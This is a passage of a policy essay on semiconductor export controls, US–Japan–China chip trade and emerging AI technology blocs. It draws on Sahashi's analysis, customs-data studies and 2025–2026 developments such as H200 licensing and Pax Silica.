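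Hayakawa and colleagues used monthly customs data from January 2021 to December 2023 to study the effect of Japan's July 2023 controls. Chinese demand might have changed for other reasons, so they compared sales to China with sales to the 42 blanket-licence destinations, and chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that Japan had not controlled. They also allowed for the effect of the American rules of October 2022. If Japan's controls reduced trade, equipment sales to China should have fallen relative to these comparisons.

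Exports instead rose after the controls started. The estimate for those months is 0.562 on a logarithmic scale, so exports were about 75% higher than the comparison would predict (e^0.562 ≈ 1.75). Between the announcement and the start, they were about 21% higher, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. Exports of inspection equipment to China roughly doubled on the same measure.

The 75% overstates the growth in Japan's equipment sales to China because it partly reflects falling exports to the comparison countries, mainly Taiwan. But exports to China did increase, and they kept increasing after the controls started.

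The most likely explanation is that the controls are narrow and Chinese factories wanted a lot of other equipment. Japanese export statistics put all chipmaking machines under one code, whether controlled or not. Chinese import statistics divide them into ten categories, and the results vary widely between them. Imports from Japan of one type of lithography machine were about five times as high as the comparison would predict. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older models, not covered by the controls, used to make power chips for electric cars. Imports of machines for physical vapour deposition, one way of laying down a thin film, were about 65% lower. China had little use for the inspection device on the list because it has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines since 2019.

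These findings don't show that the controls failed. The controls may have stopped the few machines that mattered most, but even the Chinese categories are too broad to tell. The data also end five months after the controls started. Chinese factories may have been buying early in case Japan added more items, which would mean fewer sales later. The study is still evidence against a general collapse in trade. Hayakawa and colleagues expect decoupling to stay partial based on customs data, much as Sahashi did in 2022 based on his analysis of politics.

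### Sahashi's complaint about American relaxation

By 2025 Sahashi was more worried about consistency. In his New York talk that September, he complained that allies "have to obey economic security" while the United States had started to relax its own. His example was the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the American limits. It scores about 2,400 on the measure described above. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales. Sahashi acknowledged that the H20 was not the fastest grade of chip, but it bothered him that "everything is very flexible".

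Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and charged a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

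A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. This time Beijing was holding up imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It let in limited numbers from August, but by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without import approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why.

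Chinese companies, meanwhile, had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the rules on physical exports did not prevent. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A few days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, on the Entity List with six other Southeast Asian organisations. Fukuda's *超党派で半導体規制に乗り出したアメリカ議会*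 (2026) reports that Congress is considering three more bills on chips and China, which could also affect Japanese companies.

"Relaxation" described September 2025 well but is only partly accurate for December 2026. A defender of bargaining could also object that Sahashi was comparing different goods. The United States relaxed its controls on finished chips, whereas Japan mainly controls the machines used to make them. It can be consistent to sell China some chips while denying it the means to produce its own, particularly if the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. In return for the concessions, China suspended its stricter rare-earth controls for a year. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. If that is right, there is a case for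 trading some of them away while they still have bargaining value.

I think the distinction between chips and machines is the best of these answers, and estimates in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* support it. If Washington bargains, the computing power installed in the United States peaks in 2027 at seven times what Chinese companies can use, then falls to between three and five times by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches twelve in 2027 and ends between five and seventeen by 2030. In both cases the 2030 figure depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production, which accounts for most of the range under strict controls. That production depends partly on equipment, so Japan has a security reason to keep its controls even while Nvidia sells chips to China.

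But this answer does not deal with the unfairness. When Washington relaxes a control, Nvidia gets the sales and the US government gets the tariff, while Japan gets neither. Nor did the truce over rare earths protect Japan from China's restrictions on dual-use exports to it in January 2026. The customs data suggest that Japan's controls cost it little in 2023, so "obey" may overstate the burden so far. The uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because within twenty months the United States blocked the H20, allowed it, allowed a much stronger chip and then closed a different route to American computing power. A Japanese equipment maker deciding whether to expand its Chinese business can't know which controls Washington will want Tokyo to match next.

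Sahashi observed in the 2022 chapter that many American measures taken in the name of security seemed to favour American companies, which could make allies harder to persuade. The November 2026 rule is a new example. In the five added countries, it exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. A Japanese company building a data centre in Malaysia has no such exemption.

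## Technology blocs, chip supply and AI compute

Washington makes a common front against China harder to build when it exempts American companies from a rule that binds Japanese ones. A technology bloc is a group of states that share advanced technology and coordinate their rules while restricting outsiders' access. It is narrower than a trade bloc, since members can still sell outsiders cars, clothes and food. In the 2022 chapter, Sahashi describes an "economic sphere" (経済圏) of American allies and partners, covering frontier technology and secure communications networks. Such a bloc would cover chips for training AI models but not chips for washing machines, though one Japanese company may supply the machines that make both.

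### The partnerships around the United States

Biden's officials worked through several overlapping partnerships rather than proposing a single treaty. Sahashi maps these partnerships in a diagram with the United States at the centre.

| Partnership | Members | Planned work on technology, as Sahashi reports it |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU | An agreement on research, proposals for economic resilience, and action against forced labour in supply chains |
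| Quad | United States, Japan, Australia, India | Rules for emerging technologies, technical standards, supply chains, and Open RAN, a design that lets phone networks mix different makers' equipment |
| AUKUS | Australia, Britain, United States | AI and quantum computing, alongside nuclear-powered submarines for Australia |
| Trade and Technology Council | United States, EU | Ten working groups, on subjects including export controls, investment screening, the use of AI and chip supply |
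| Indo-Pacific Economic Framework | United States and Asia-Pacific countries | The digital economy, supply chains and infrastructure |

Sahashi thinks Washington preferred small groups, often of military allies, because their members were more likely to carry out what they agreed. In November 2021 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the purpose was to shape a favourable international environment in which to face China, and he dropped the old assumption that China would change.

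None of the five groupings included all the governments that mattered for chips. Taiwan belonged to none of them, and the Netherlands took part only through the EU. When the United States wanted controls on chipmaking machines, it approached Japan and the Netherlands directly.

More countries than expected joined the talks on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework when Biden launched them in Tokyo in May 2022. But Sahashi saw little chance that the United States would negotiate over access to its own market, so a country that gave up Chinese business for the partnership could not expect to sell more to the United States in return.

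### Friedberg's five futures

Sahashi sets the bloc among several possible futures for the world economy. He takes them from Friedberg (2022), in *The Growing Rivalry Between America and China and the Future of Globalization*, a later article by the Princeton political scientist who had proposed "partial disengagement" from China. The five types in Sahashi's table are:

- **Re-globalisation:** integration continues much as before.
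- **De-globalisation:** integration breaks down.
- **Globalization 3.0:** integration continues with China at its centre.
- **Regional blocs:** the world economy divides by geography.
- **A value-based bloc, or Globalization 2.5:** allies and friendly countries form an economic sphere of their own.

Sahashi writes that Friedberg thinks the first and third would be difficult to achieve and a complete breakdown is unlikely, which leaves the two kinds of bloc. Sahashi cautions that these are simplified ideal types that Friedberg did not base on quantitative tests, but he finds them suggestive because they reflect views in the American policy community. They are better evidence of what officials might attempt than of what will happen. Friedberg also doesn't specify how much trade would have to move inside a bloc to produce the fifth type.

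A reply, *Fixing the Current System or Moving Toward a Value-Based Globalization* (2022), argues that Friedberg overstates the role of politics and understates that of technology. On this view, governments provide the framework for globalisation, but markets and technology drive it. The history of chips supports both sides. American companies moved manufacturing to East Asia mainly to save money, with little direction from the US government, but governments now decide who may buy the most advanced chips.

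### Doubts about American leadership and the cost of self-sufficiency

Sahashi doubted that Washington could do enough to create an economic sphere and lead in writing its rules. Political division at home had weakened support for open trade, so the United States could hardly return to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade agreement that Trump had left. Policies that favoured American companies made it even harder to win over allies.

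In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked firms throughout the chip supply chain for data on their inventories, demand and deliveries. They included allied companies such as TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars. Sahashi reports widespread unease that the request could expose trade secrets. A bloc needs some of this information to find shortages, but a foundry's order book reveals its customers' plans, and Washington was promoting new factories by Intel, which competes with TSMC and Samsung.

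Security and cooperation also conflict in research. Sahashi asks how efficiently the United States can do research without Chinese partners. The US Justice Department's "China Initiative" investigated scientists of Chinese background suspected of leaking technology, but prosecutors often struggled to prove any leak. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2022, and the department then dropped the programme's name. Silicon Valley companies worried about losing skilled migrants.

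Making chips without foreign suppliers would also be very expensive. Sahashi cites David Sacks, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, for an estimate that self-sufficiency would cost the United States about $1 trillion. Congress was then considering $52 billion in subsidies, about 5% of that. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), from the US chip industry's lobby group, the SIA, gives a similar figure, but for every region to have its own complete supply chain. If Sacks had that estimate in mind, the American share would be lower. The law that Biden signed in August 2022 also included a 25% tax credit for chip manufacturing, so the subsidies understate the total support, but the gap is still very large.

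This is a stronger argument against national self-sufficiency than against a bloc, because members of a bloc can specialise. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) puts the savings from the global division of labour at $45 billion to $125 billion a year. It also counts at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region held more than 65% of the market. A bloc would keep much of the saving, but it would still have the dependence on factories in Taiwan that worried Sahashi.

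### Following an AI accelerator through the chain

Sahashi describes chips as the base technology for AI and other emerging technologies. Developers train and run AI models using compute, processing power that comes mostly from advanced chips in data centres. Sahashi does not work out what a bloc would mean for compute, so readers have to infer the consequences. An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H200, a chip built for the calculations in AI models, is a useful example.

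Nvidia designs its chips in the United States with mostly American software. A bloc could offer that software to a new designer in India and refuse it to one in China. Japan has little influence over chip design because American companies control both the leading designs and the software used to make them.

Japan's position is much stronger in equipment and materials. Its companies had 31% of the world equipment market and 48% of the materials market in 2021, according to figures in Akabane. American companies had 35% of the equipment market, and those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had 22%. Together they held 88%, so a joint refusal to sell would leave a Chinese factory with few suppliers outside China. If Japan stayed out, the factory could replace some American machines with Japanese ones. The Netherlands alone can block China's access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines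 because ASML has no competitor, although the Institute of Geoeconomics mentions reports from December 2025 that China had built a prototype.

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200. A bloc could bar TSMC from making such chips for Chinese designers while still letting it supply Nvidia, and the foreign direct product rule already gives Washington much of this power. Japan doesn't yet have a factory that can make these chips. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, makes 12- to 28-nanometre chips, which aren't advanced enough for a leading accelerator. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with about ¥1.7 trillion in state support for 2022–2025, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It relies on technology from IBM and machines from ASML, and Akabane expects its main market to be the United States. If Rapidus succeeds, the bloc will have another source of advanced chips outside Taiwan, but Japan will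 still need the other members.

The accelerator also needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory, so Seoul and Washington would have the most influence over who gets it. Japan had a large memory maker, Elpida, until it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. Micron then bought the company, which had built an advanced factory in Hiroshima, for ¥60 billion. Wafers from Hiroshima and Kumamoto still go abroad for packaging, so Japan doesn't control that step either.

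Finally, the accelerator goes into a data centre. A bloc could approve the shipment, limit the number of chips, or forbid the owner to rent computing power to outsiders. The US rule of November 2026 applies part of this idea to Chinese companies. Japan is mainly a customer at this stage of the supply chain.

Japan's leverage therefore comes early in the supply chain and takes years to have an effect. If Japan refuses to sell an etching machine, Chinese companies keep the accelerators they already have, but a Chinese factory may make fewer in future. Washington can change the supply of finished accelerators within weeks by granting or refusing licences. This strengthens Sahashi's complaint about American flexibility, because Japan's restrictions work only if they last for years, and Washington's accelerator licences are the easiest part of the controls to trade away at a summit.

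### Rival AI blocs in 2026

An American-led bloc of roughly the kind Sahashi described has begun to form under Trump. Like the administration Sahashi was writing about, Trump's has relied on existing partners. The State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology institute ITIF, lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the first signatories and counts 25 by August 2026. Five of the first seven appear in Sahashi's 2022 diagram. So do India, which has since joined, and the EU, whose signature the European Commission announced in June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

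Pax Silica covers energy and mining as well as the frontier technology and secure networks that Sahashi discusses, because data centres need electricity and chips need minerals. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers saw it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, while the State Department maintained that it was more about AI than chips.

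Ten countries moved closer to forming a technology bloc in November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. Because Qatar and the UAE are monarchies, Friedberg's term "value-based" does not fit the group well. Sahashi's Japanese label for the same type of bloc, an economic sphere of "allies and friendly countries", fits better.

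China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which grew from 29 members to 38 by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Many governments want to use both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of the Chinese group about three weeks later (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). The State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while seriously supporting a competing vision. Singapore, an original signatory of Pax Silica, is nevertheless considering joining the Chinese organisation.

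Companies also combine technology from both sides. Humain, a Saudi AI company, has built a platform on a Chinese model, while Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". A bloc that controls chips does not automatically control which models people run on them, especially when anyone can download them.

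Chinese developers are also catching up despite having weaker chips. The Institute of Geoeconomics judged in May that chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon still lagged behind the H200. Chan and Tang report that China is closing the gap in both chipmaking and AI but still trails the United States. American officials and companies say that Chinese developers narrow the gap by extracting capabilities from American models, which Beijing denies. If they are right, chip controls alone cannot stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap this way.

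Compute still matters. The number of people or automated agents a country can serve at once depends heavily on how many chips it has, and a comparison of the best models doesn't measure that. Sahashi's premise that AI depends on chips is sound, but control of the chips has not stopped Chinese developers from narrowing the gap in models.

### Plans A, A+, B and C

In New York in September 2025, Sahashi described four options for Japan's foreign policy, which differ partly in how far Japan would rely on the leader of such a technology bloc. Plan A keeps the American alliance at the core of Japanese policy. Plan A+ adds closer relations with countries such as Britain, Australia and South Korea. Under Plan B, Japan would follow a foreign policy independent of the United States, and under Plan C it would align with China.

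He favours A+ and doubts that anyone in Japan takes B or C seriously. China has too little credibility with the Japanese public to replace the United States. Independence is the more likely danger, because voters who trust neither power might want Japan to act independently. If many allies did the same, he said, the world would become "nearly a jungle". The other middle powers cannot take over the role America leaves, so he called cooperation with them "just an ad hoc solution, but better than nothing".

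Sahashi called the 2025 trade and investment agreement with Washington a good deal for the United States but not for Japan, and said that as a taxpayer he worried about whether the promised investment would pay off. The Institute of Geoeconomics puts that investment at roughly $550 billion, some of it for chip materials and equipment.

His January 2026 briefing is more critical of Washington. Under Trump, Sahashi writes, "we now see economic security without a command center". He doesn't explain the phrase in the slides, but on a later one he calls China policy a "chimera" of negotiators, economic hawks, security hawks and people who expect a clash of civilisations, in which the president, as negotiator, is dominant. He probably means that nobody turns these groups' aims into one consistent policy. That would be a serious problem for a bloc, because members need to know which American official's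 rules will still apply next year.

The San Francisco Declaration is a possible example. The State Department released it four days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes it as a message to China. It may have been planned pressure before a negotiation, or security officials may have been pursuing their own policy while the president sought a deal, and an ally would have trouble telling which.

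In the briefing, Sahashi still supports A+, because Japan could replace American military help only at extraordinary cost. But he now wants to "institutionalize" cooperation with Europe, Canada, South Korea and Australia, a more ambitious plan than the ad hoc solution of 2025. He also complains that some politicians deliberately blur the difference between A+ and B by presenting independence from the United States as just an increase in Japanese autonomy.

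In his August 2026 Carnegie article, Sahashi says that Japan is still upgrading Plan A to A-plus and has not fallen back on Plan B. He describes Japan as an additional hub in a regional network that still depends on the United States, and says Japan's large investments there are partly meant to stabilise the alliance. He says Japan would be forced onto a different path if the alliance no longer seemed able to help defend Japanese territory. Since his example is military, unfair chip rules alone would probably not be enough to force that change, though they could weaken the trust the alliance depends on.

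Sahashi does not apply the four plans to chips. Independence looks even less practical for chips than for defence, since Rapidus needs an American licence, Dutch machines and probably American customers. A+ offers more because Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what an accelerator needs and could agree on terms before Washington asks them to match its next control. One obvious demand would be the exemption that American companies already have when building data centres in Malaysia.
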